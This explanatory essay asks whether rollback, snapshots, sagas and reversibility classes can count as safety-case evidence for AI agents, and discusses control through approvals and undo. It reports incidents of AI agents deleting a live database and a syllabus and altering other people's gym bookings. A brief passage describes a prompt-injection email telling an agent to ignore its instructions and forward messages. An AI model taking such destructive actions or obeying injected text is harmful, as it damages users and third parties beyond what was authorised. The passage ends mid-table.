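# Rollback, checkpoints and undo as evidence that damage by AI agents is reversible

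## AI agents, saved state and safety cases

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a database client, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Agents edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money, and they sometimes make mistakes. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database, and the technology press has since reported several similar accidents. Companies that build agents often respond to concerns about such damage by pointing to snapshots, version control and other ways to restore a system to an earlier state. An error that someone can reverse in a minute matters less than one that nobody can reverse, but the claim that an error is reversible is a safety claim and needs evidence. When does "it can be undone" count as evidence that an agent is safe enough to use?

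### How an agent acts

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it replies, an agent works in a loop. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. It has four parts: the model, the tools, a "harness" (the software around the model that carries its instructions and limits) and an environment (the files, websites and systems within its reach). The environment matters because an agent on a laptop inside a company network can do damage that the same agent on a private phone cannot.

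The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to actions. An application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a file's path and the new text for a file-editing tool. The application carries out the operation and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to produce the next reply. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's own servers carry out the operation, and the application's developer usually sees the call only after it has finished.

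Some calls only fetch information, such as today's weather or a row in a database. Others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the model's own text, such as sending an email, editing a file or updating a record. These changes happen immediately. As Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cordon*, the software that runs today's agents treats each call as a separate operation. It checks or approves the call, executes it directly on the real system and passes the result back for the next step. This is convenient because an agent that has edited a program usually needs to run it next, but it also means there is no later stage at which the change waits for someone to confirm it.

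A person can control a single call only before it runs, by granting or refusing permission, and many users give that up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching, but an interruption comes after some of the calls have run. When Anthropic gathered those figures, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. In current versions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

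### One session, three places

A developer at a small online shop might ask an agent to fix the fault that prints wrong postcodes on delivery labels and to tell the customer who complained.

The agent first edits the program file that prints the labels. The file is on the developer's laptop, and the edit overwrites the old text. Claude Code saves a copy of a file in its own data before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version by pressing the escape key twice.

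Then the agent runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. This one moves the postcodes into a new column and deletes the old one. The agent runs the command on the laptop, but it changes the database that takes live orders, which is on a server the shop rents from a hosting company. Anthropic lists databases, outside services and deployments among the things Claude Code cannot checkpoint, so its saved copies do not include the old column. That column survives only if the shop or the hosting company kept a copy of the database.

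Finally, the agent emails the customer to say that the fault is gone. One copy of the email is stored in the shop's sent folder and another on a server run by the customer's email provider. The developer can delete the copy in the sent folder but has no access to the other.

Suppose the developer now finds that the postcodes are still wrong and rewinds the session. This restores the program file but doesn't reverse the migration or recall the email. The shop is arguably worse off than before the rewind, because the old program uses a column that no longer exists and the customer has an email that is false.

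Actions like that email make up a small part of what agents do, at least by count. Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and judged that only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately from the text around it, but whether a deletion is reversible often depends on backups that this text doesn't mention. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call also gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many file edits. If a session of a hundred calls ends with one email to a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the session has still had an effect that nobody can take back.

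### Ways to keep an earlier state

Several mechanisms can preserve what an agent is about to change. They differ in how far they reach, but each has a short definition.

A snapshot is a stored copy of a disk, database or folder as it stood at one moment. Hosting companies commonly take them on a schedule, such as nightly or hourly.

A checkpoint is a saved point in an agent's session that the user can return to. It may cover files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says that every user prompt in Claude Code creates a new checkpoint, and that the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both.

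A version control system, most often Git, stores successive versions of a project's files and records who changed what. Developers save each version deliberately and can compare it with others or return to it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to keep using version control for permanent history, because it designed checkpoints for quick recovery within a session.

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it restorable for a fixed period, after which the system erases it permanently. The recycle bin on a personal computer works in a similar way, as does the deletion of files and accounts on many online services.

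A database transaction groups several changes so that the database applies either all of them or none. A commit makes the changes permanent, and an abort discards them. If the shop's migration ran inside a transaction and failed halfway, an abort would restore the old column. After a successful commit, the shop could no longer abort and would have to look for a backup. In Git, "commit" instead means saving a version, which makes going back easier. Chen and colleagues apply the database sense to agents, so a change to local files commits when it reaches the real workspace, and an outward action commits when it is sent to a service, a user or a network address.

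Two measures describe how good a restore is. The recovery point is the moment to which the restore returns the data, which determines how much recent work is lost. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. If the shop has a snapshot from two in the morning and the migration goes wrong at four in the afternoon, a restore erases fourteen hours of orders, including those unrelated to the agent. If copying the data back takes three hours, the shop can't print labels until seven in the evening. Hourly snapshots would cut the lost work to an hour at most but would not shorten the three-hour wait.

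Organisations usually encounter the first of these measures as a target, the recovery point objective. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage". VITA's *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from the Virginia state government's technology glossary, ties it to the amount of data an organisation can lose since its last backup, and also gives a second sense, the longest period of loss it can tolerate. An objective is what someone has decided they need, and a given restore may not meet it. People who write "our recovery point is one hour" do not always make clear whether they mean the target or what a restore achieved.

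### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack, unlike the agent's mistakes discussed so far. Someone plants text in what an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the material it works on as text, and may fail to keep them apart. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains instructions to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The shop's agent is also exposed, because it has to read the customer's complaint before answering it. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers to try to get past its defences, but writes that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee". An attacker can do more with an agent that has more tools. An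 attacker can also deliberately target the backups needed for recovery, which an ordinary error would damage only by chance.

### Safety cases

Safety cases are an established way for engineers to argue that a dangerous system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of high-rise housing later did the same. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case for AI as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Earlier definitions are similar. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, wrote of a system that is "safe enough in a given operational context", and the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases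 at AISI* uses the phrase "a particular training or deployment context". All these definitions tie safety to a setting, which matters for recovery because an undo button that works well for text files on a laptop is of little use when the agent is working on a live database.

A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask for a claim that states precisely what "safe" means. The argument is the easiest part to skip. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that gives evidence, but no argument, for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, quoted in training slides by the security consultancy NCC Group (2026), requires the argument to explain why the evidence supports the claim. It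 also includes assumptions among the things the argument must connect.

For example, the shop could claim that if the agent damages the order database, staff can restore it within two hours to a state no more than one hour old. It might support this claim with the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The hosting company's manual describes hourly snapshots | The company offers the feature |
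| The shop's settings page has snapshots switched on | The feature is active for this database |
| The snapshot list has an entry for every hour of the past week | The schedule runs |
| Last Tuesday an employee restored a snapshot to a spare server in 50 minutes and checked the orders against the originals | The restore works on this data, and fast enough |
| The agent's login has no right to delete snapshots | The copies outlast a mistake by the agent |

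The argument is that hourly copies limit the loss to an hour, that the trial restore took well under two hours, and that the agent cannot delete the copies in the meantime. It assumes, among other things, that somebody notices the damage before the hosting company discards the last good snapshot. The claim covers only the database, so the email to the customer needs a separate case.

The trial restore is evidence that the snapshot feature works in this deployment, which is what the claim is about. The manual shows only that the feature exists, since it would read the same for a company that had never switched snapshots on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in safety cases into kinds. The trial restore would be empirical evidence, because someone ran a test and observed the outcome. A consultant's opinion that the backups look sound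 would be expert judgement, which is useful where tests are incomplete.

Claude Code's checkpoints show that a rollback feature can exist and still fail to restore files. They work for the edits they cover, but Anthropic warns that they do not track changes that shell commands make to files. If the shop's migration script also rewrote a file on the laptop, a rewind would leave the rewritten version in place. By default, Claude Code also deletes a session's saved file copies about 30 days after the last copy was saved, and a rewind to a missing copy can end with the message "No files were restored".

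Backups also fail in less predictable ways. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost a finished season. The backup system failed, so the team had to recut everything from raw footage. Whether an agent deleted the edit is disputed, since the broadcaster TV4 blamed human error, but the backup failure would have been just as damaging either way. In another case, a law professor in Chicago used Dropbox to recover his syllabus and a year of lecture notes after Claude deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

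Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that the most advanced AI systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases for them do not exist. The claim that one database can be restored is much narrower, and an employee can test it in an afternoon, which favours using recovery as evidence. But the test result goes out of date. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should cover a system from early development until its retirement, and they borrow the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a system. A trial restore from March is weak evidence in June if the agent has since gained access to a second database that nobody backs up.

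## What it means to reverse an action

People use the word "undo" for at least four different operations, and they don't leave the world in the same condition.

The online shop example illustrates all of them. If the developer restores the saved copy of the label program, every character of the old file comes back. This is restoration, the exact return of an earlier state within a stated boundary (here, one file). If the agent charges a customer twice and the shop refunds one payment, the customer has the right amount of money, but the bank statement shows three entries where there should be one. The refund is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it. If the shop publishes a wrong price and then deletes the post, it removes the visible trace, but anyone who read the price still knows it. If the developer deletes an email that is still waiting in a queue, the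 customer never receives it. The developer has discarded the action before its release, so there is nothing to reverse.

### Protected and real actions

Database engineers worked on these differences long before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary change to a database record, is one the system can undo, and must if the transaction aborts. A real action is one that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings, and the commit of a transaction.

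Undoing a protected action requires a log. Each time the system changes a record, it logs the old and new values. To abort, it works backward through the log and restores the old values. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth, and notes that retracing his steps did not revive the Minotaur, because it was not a protected object.

Gray's solution for real actions is to log them and perform them only when the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, a cash machine, for example, dispenses nothing. Each deferred action carries an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that a system restarting after a crash can detect and discard duplicates. Chen and colleagues observed that most agents have no such waiting stage.

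After a commit, only a further transaction can alter the result. For example, a company that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray traces this practice to bookkeeping, where the rule is to annotate an error and add a compensating entry, never to alter the books, so that they show both the mistake and its correction. Restoring an old copy of the books would remove the evidence of both, so compensation is sometimes better even where restoration is possible.

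Gray also describes a case that is hard to fit into this scheme, in which a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The customer sees one purchase, but for the airline the seat was a separate, completed transaction, which the travel agent cannot abort alone. The travel agent has to run a compensating transaction, in this case cancelling the reservation on whatever terms the airline offers. Gray suggests that each completed booking should record its compensating transaction, to be run if the trip is cancelled. If no other option works, that transaction can send a person a request for help.

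### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this approach in 1987 under the name "saga", and Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, later set out its rules formally. A saga is a long job made of steps T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating step, which they label CT. If the job stops after step k has committed, the full sequence of events is:

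T1, T2, …, Tk, CTk, …, CT2, CT1

Suppose the shop's agent reserves stock and charges the customer's card, but then can't book a courier because the courier is full. The agent refunds the card and then releases the stock. It doesn't cancel the courier, because that booking never committed. The final step of a saga has no compensating step, because the job is complete once that step commits. It therefore makes sense to put an action that can't be undone last, such as emailing the customer that the parcel is on its way.

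Reverse order matters when undoing one step depends on having already undone a later one. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, notes that the undo steps need not follow the exact reverse of the original order and that some may run in parallel.

A compensating step may not restore the database to its old state, because other people can see the results of a committed step and act on them. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham write that a compensating step undoes the effects of its partner "from a semantic point of view". In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz call a transaction "externalized" when another transaction has read its changes.

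Korth and his co-authors give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them taken, on a system that has so far rejected 10 requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. A second customer asks for three and is turned away, which raises the count of rejections to 11. Then the first customer cancels, and the flight is back to 95 reserved seats. If the first customer had never called, the second would have had their three seats, and the system would show 98 reservations and 10 rejections. The cancellation worked as designed, but the second customer still has no seats. The researchers nevertheless regard this outcome as intuitively acceptable.

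Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable in each case. When a customer returns goods to a shop, the shop may give a full refund or store credit. If it has already ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, it must also decide whether to reverse those steps. Korth and his co-authors also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun. If an agent refunds the card and then crashes before releasing the stock, the shop has lost the sale and still can't sell the goods to anyone else.

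### Five classes of agent action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply these distinctions to the tool calls of AI agents. They define five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Name | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | The party that acted can put back a recorded prior state that no outsider has seen changed |
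| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing suffices, as with disclosed data or destroyed originals |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three requirements. The prior state must be fully recorded, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The party that acted must already be able to write that state back without help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. It may list every row that an agent deleted from an order database, but a login without write access can't put the rows back, and the log can't undo what a supplier has already done in response to the change.

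A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme does not cover faulty tools. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. An unfamiliar call gets R4 by default. An operator may lower a class by documenting a reason, such as a backup made before each call, but may not lower the class of a disclosure. R3 covers access rights, credentials, availability and physical changes, a grouping that Waghmare and Sufi admit is somewhat mixed. They suggest letting an agent act alone at R0 and R1 but never at R4.

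The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. A large charge to the wrong customer is compensable, but it might leave that customer unable to pay rent for a week. A spelling mistake in a public announcement is irreversible once people have read it, but it will do little harm.

### Scoring a whole task

A class describes one action, while a company deciding whether to deploy an agent usually wants a judgement about a whole task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a single number. They use four classes: idempotent (I), for actions that leave the world unchanged; reversible (R), for actions with an exact inverse; compensable (K); and irreversible (X). If A(T) is the set of tools available for task T, the reversibility ratio is:

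ρ(T) = |{a ∈ A(T) : class(a) ∈ {I, R}}| ÷ |A(T)|

The ratio is the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. Suppose the shop's agent has eight tools. Three only look things up. Three make changes the agent can exactly reverse, such as setting a flag on an order. One sends email, and one erases customer records that have no backup. The ratio is therefore 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

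The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent runs, but it counts tools, not calls. If the shop adds two more lookup tools, the ratio rises to 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, although the agent can still erase the same records. Zhai and his co-authors also use the ratio, ρ, to estimate that a run of n calls will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that can't be fully undone, or ten in 40 calls at a ratio of 0.75. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that edits files 39 times and sends one email has made only one such call.

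*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a sequence of actions by its weakest step. Each step scores between 0 and 1, depending on how well a known inverse would undo it. An exact inverse can score as high as 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on an outside party scores 0. Five fully reversible edits followed by one email therefore score 0. This is harsh on long tasks, but it prevents many harmless steps from masking a bad one. A person has to write the underlying labels by hand, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that those labels may be wrong.

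The two schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to an outsider as R4, whether or not anyone can later delete the message. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date but can't make the recipient forget a password, so the stricter rule is safer when nobody has checked what the email contains.

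### Six actions classified

The verdicts below apply the rules of Waghmare and Sufi to six common actions. Each assumes an ordinary deployment.

| Action | Kind of undo available | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | Restoration from a saved copy | R1 |
| Committing to a local Git repository | Restoration by moving the branch back | R1 |
| Pushing to a public repository | Removal of the visible trace | R4 |
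| Dropping a database table that has a backup | Restoration by staff | R3 |
| Charging a card, with a refund available | Compensation | R2 |
| Publishing a post, with deletion available | Removal of the visible trace | R4 |

An edit to a private file can be reversed if the agent's software saved the old version first, the agent can write to the file, and nobody else has read the new version. These conditions often fail. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs of an agent on test tasks and found that only 15 of the 59 calls that added text to a file met their conditions for a private, restorable change. In their file experiments, they classified an edit as R4 if no copy of the old version had been saved.

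A developer can undo a local commit by moving the branch back to the previous version. Waghmare and Sufi rate the tool R1, though they found in testing that the documented undo is incomplete when a merge is in progress. If a colleague has built further work on the commit, moving the branch back affects that work too.

A push to a public repository sends the same commit to a server where anyone can copy it. The developer can later remove it from the public branch, but cannot control copies that others have already downloaded. The push is therefore R4 even if the commit is a harmless bug fix that three people have seen, because the class depends on whether recovery is possible. A company can still authorise such pushes because they do little damage. If the commit contained a password, the developer should change the password. This is compensation because it makes the leaked password useless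 but leaves it public.

The dropped table is the most debatable case. If the backup is complete and the agent's own login can restore it, the deletion looks like R1. In most companies, however, an employee or the hosting provider has to run the restore, and the service is unavailable in the meantime. Either fact puts the action in R3. If the backup is nightly, orders placed since the last copy may exist nowhere else. Losing them is unrecoverable destruction, which makes the action R4 because the worst effect sets the class.

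A charge is compensable when the shop can refund it in full at a known cost and the customer accepts the refund as putting things right. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded. If the charge overdrew the customer's account and the bank added a fee, refunding the original sum doesn't cover the fee.

Restoration requires that no outsider has seen the change, so deleting a public post does not qualify. People easily mistake it for restoration because the platform looks as it did before. Deleting a draft that the agent never published would meet the requirement, since the shop could do so before anyone outside read it.

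### The same tool in different deployments

All these verdicts depend on facts that can't be learned from a tool's name. A tool called "push" may send code to a public site or to a private server that only one developer uses. Similarly, "drop table" may delete a table from a scratch database or from the one that stores live orders.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this by typing drafts into web forms, closing the browser tab and reopening it. An unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in an editor with formatting came back in none of the three. If the page had stored a copy on the computer at every change, the draft came back in all three. The test shows that "close tab" has no single class, but it can't be used to rank the browsers because they ran under different settings.

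A call's effects also depend on its inputs. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can invoke a function that changes data. During the review of their labels, an AI-generated suggestion rated a tool for searching a web page R0 because it appeared only to search, but the tool also had an option to write the results to a file. Their classifier therefore uses a call's inputs as well as the tool's name, and rates a call lower only when the inputs match a narrowly defined safe form.

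### How contestable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. They gave each tool a draft class with AI assistance. They rated 333 tools R0, mostly because those tools only read information. Of the other 203, they provisionally rated 115 as R4 (irreversible) and only 31 as R1 (restorable).

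Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated nine individually, approved AI-proposed ratings for another 139 in batches, and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their draft label, 67 moved to a higher class and six moved to a lower one. His ratings mostly matched the draft at the extremes, for 28 of the 34 tools drafted as R0 and 30 of the 34 drafted as R4. They matched much less often in between. Of the 31 tools drafted as restorable (R1), he kept one there and moved the other 30 to a higher class.

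Much of this disagreement concerns where an action's effects end. Suppose an agent changes a shared calendar entry and the calendar automatically notifies the guests. The registry's convention is to class the change by whether the entry itself can be recovered, without counting the incidental notification. A reviewer who counts the notification will choose a higher class. People can also disagree about who could carry out the recovery and whether to allow for the chance that it fails.

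Waghmare and Sufi also compared the registry's labels with the hints that toolmakers attach to their own tools under MCP. A hint can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with systems outside a closed environment. They converted these hints into classes and found comparable information for 481 tools. The class differed from the registry's label for 118 of them, and was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. Ten tools that the registry rates R4 came out as R0 because their makers had marked them read-only. The conversion cannot produce R2, since no hint covers refunds or other compensation, so all 13 comparable tools drafted as R2 necessarily differed.

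The accuracy of the labels is unknown, because measuring it requires correct answers to compare against, and nobody has run all these tools in realistic deployments and tried to recover from each. The 51% from the review and the 75% from the hints are therefore not accuracy rates. The 115 out of 203 is a count of draft opinions, which the review compares with the opinions of one of their authors, who saw the AI's suggestions before deciding. Where the hints and the registry differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and both could be wrong even where they agree.

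The review's 51% match rate also depends on its sample, which included every tool drafted as R1 or R2. These classes had the most disagreement but make up only 9% of the registry. If the match rate within each class held for the whole registry, the overall rate would be about 74%. Waghmare and Sufi originally proposed an experiment in which three people would rate the tools, which would have measured agreement properly, but they did not carry it out.

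A company that finds one of its agent's tools listed as R1 therefore has a reason to test the recovery, but not yet to rely on it. Waghmare and Sufi ask for more than an undo command before anyone claims restoration: the saved prior state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for work done since, and a boundary that excludes irreversible external effects.

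## The argument that recovery makes agent errors tolerable

A company that lets an agent work unattended usually argues that the agent will sometimes make mistakes but that these are tolerable because staff can reverse them, rather than defending each tool call separately. This recovery argument is attractive because the company only has to show that it can repair the result, without predicting what the model will do.

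### The five premises

In its strongest form, the argument concerns one agent in one deployment. It has five premises.

1. Coverage: the company has already captured everything the agent can change.
2. Survival: the saved copy and the power to restore it lie beyond the agent's reach.
3. Notice: staff find the damage, and work out when it began, before the last clean copy expires.
4. Restoration: the restore works, soon enough, without destroying later work or repeating earlier acts.
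5. Confinement: no effect has reached a person or system outside the state that staff restore.

Proponents conclude that an error requires at most one restore, which takes some staff time and causes a short interruption, so the agent can act without a person approving each step.

The argument needs all five premises. If the online shop is 95% sure of each one and they are independent, it should be only 77% sure that they all hold (0.95 to the fifth power). They are rarely independent, though, because a single decision can make several of them false. For example, giving the agent the administrator's login at the hosting company lets it change systems that nobody has backed up and also delete the snapshots.

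Even when all five hold, recovery limits the damage from each error but not the number of errors. A shop will barely notice restoring its order database once a year, but if it has to do so every week, it needs a better agent.

### What goes wrong when a premise is false

Without coverage there is nothing to restore from. The shop's rewind brought back the label program but not the deleted database column, which it did not cover. Gaps are easy to miss because a working system consists of more than files and records. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, lists what a complete recovery package may need: the earlier configuration, tool versions, the switches that turn features on and off, and any steps needed to restore the service.

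Recovery works only if the backups survive the agent's error. A nightly snapshot lets a shop restore its database after a bad migration, but not after a command that deletes the snapshots along with the database.

People can fail to notice damage in time even when the copies are safe. Suppose the hosting company keeps snapshots for 30 days, and the shop discovers 40 days after the migration that it swapped the postcodes of customers who share a surname. Every remaining snapshot contains the swapped postcodes. If staff had found the fault after ten days, they would still have needed to know when it began, because restoring the previous day's copy would have brought it back.

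Restoring a shop's data from a backup can fail in several ways. The backup may not load, or it may take two days to load when the shop can be down for only two hours. It may load correctly but erase every order placed since it was made. It may also bring back a queue of orders marked unpaid that the shop has since charged, so customers pay twice.

A restore can succeed completely and still leave damage in place if the agent changed something outside the restored system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered bookings at an Australian gym to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Restoring every file on the user's own computer would not have given the other customer their place back.

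### The case for checking afterwards

There are good reasons for the recovery argument. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version for AI agents. It describes a runtime, the software that carries out the actions a model proposes, and distinguishes "pre-facto" validation, in which a person judges an action before it runs, from "post-facto" validation, in which the person checks the result. The paper argues that checking the result is often much easier, because code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it. A shop owner may not know whether a migration script is correct, but can see at a glance that a label has the wrong postcode.

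Patil and his co-authors don't claim that this is always true. They write that it is probably better to taste a cake than to check the recipe, but that for an audit report it might be better to check the process. An audit report can look right and still be wrong, so checking afterwards works best when errors are visible in the result. The notice premise depends on the same condition.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo for databases. It can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees the reversal but slows the system down. It can also prompt the model to write a reverse command along with the original one, then try both on a small mock database and show the user the outcome, but this reverse command is not guaranteed to work. For calls to outside services, GoEX records whether each reverse command worked, so the model should be wrong about a given call only once.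 That record cannot restore the data if the call deleted the only copy.

In *GoEX*'s running example, a user asks an assistant to email their boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Patil and his co-authors accept that nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed. For such cases they propose "damage confinement", or limiting in advance what the agent can reach, for instance by letting it read emails but not send them. That restriction would prevent the mistake, but it would also stop the assistant from sending the email the user asked for.

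The alternative to checking afterwards is to approve each step, which is slow. Anthropic's autonomy study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and warns that rules requiring it would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Defenders of the recovery argument often add that users stop reading the approval requests. Anthropic's figures do not measure that, but they show that many experienced users turn the requests off. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its own alternative is for people to watch the agent and step in, which is different from relying on undo.

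The argument fits how software developers already work. A coding agent can make changes on its own branch, a separate line of work in Git, and nothing reaches the main program until someone merges the branch. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes extending this practice to email, calendars and shared documents, mainly by holding actions in a queue until someone reviews them. The blogger writes that "You don't need perfect monitoring if you can undo the damage," and also argues that people give agents less access than would be useful because they can't undo mistakes. For example, someone who won't let an agent send email might let it write drafts.

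The best examples, however, come from software, which Anthropic notes is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before they release it. A coding agent on a private branch nearly meets all five premises, but the same agent with a login to the shop's email account does not, because a sent message has already left the shop.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) makes a broader case for rollback as something that banks, platforms and other institutions could provide. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. With similar arrangements for agents, two people could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But rollback seems unable to reverse some of the unintended actions listed in the paper as ones it might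 undo, such as leaks of sensitive information, because whoever receives the information can keep a copy.

They also raise an objection to the recovery argument that applies even if all five premises are true. If undo is easy, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Whoever runs the rollback service then pays for other people's carelessness. Merchants might also resist rollback, since they would struggle to predict demand if customers' agents could cancel orders freely. Chan and his co-authors suggest charging for rollback through insurance premiums or deductibles, so that careless users bear part of the cost.

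Rollback is uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines correcting a fact in an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing a completed payment or deletion, so the number that deal with outside effects may be much smaller. Systems for particular settings have appeared since GoEX. *AgentRewind* (2026) lists one for web browsing and another that restores the files and running programs in an agent's sandbox. A more general design, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus an inverse, "if available", for each committed effect.

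### STRATUS, an agent with an undo stack

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system based on the recovery argument. STRATUS repairs faults without human help in cloud systems, the groups of servers that run online services. It has one agent to detect faults, one to diagnose them, one to attempt repairs and one to undo repairs that go badly. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and never at the same time.

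A repair works like a database transaction. The repair agent first records the state of the system and then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first, along with the earlier state of whatever the command changed. When the commands have finished, STRATUS calculates how badly the system is doing:

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

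Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. A complete crash scores infinity. If the repair does not raise the score, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent takes the entries off the stack one at a time and restores each earlier state in reverse order, as a saga does.

The researchers call this rule "transactional non-regression". It lets a repair make things worse temporarily, as long as they end up no worse than before. In one of their examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program and the score climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes everything, which returns the score to 15.

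Chen, Pan and their co-authors prove that the score between repairs never rises above its starting value. The proof assumes "faithful undo", which means that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. This assumption is close to the restoration premise, so the proof does not show that the premise is true. To make undo faithful in practice, STRATUS refuses any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is a practical challenge when programs keep internal state or interact with outside systems.

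The score can also miss damage. Deleting ten-year-old invoices might trigger no alerts and harm no machines, so if the rules failed to block the deletion, the score would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The proof covers only what the other agents see between repairs. A customer who tried to place an order while the score stood at 30 would have seen a broken website, and returning the score to 15 would not bring back the sale.

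The team tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into emulated cloud systems. On AIOpsLab, which has 13 repair problems, they also ran versions without retries or without undo. All the results below use GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| System | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
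| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 223 seconds |

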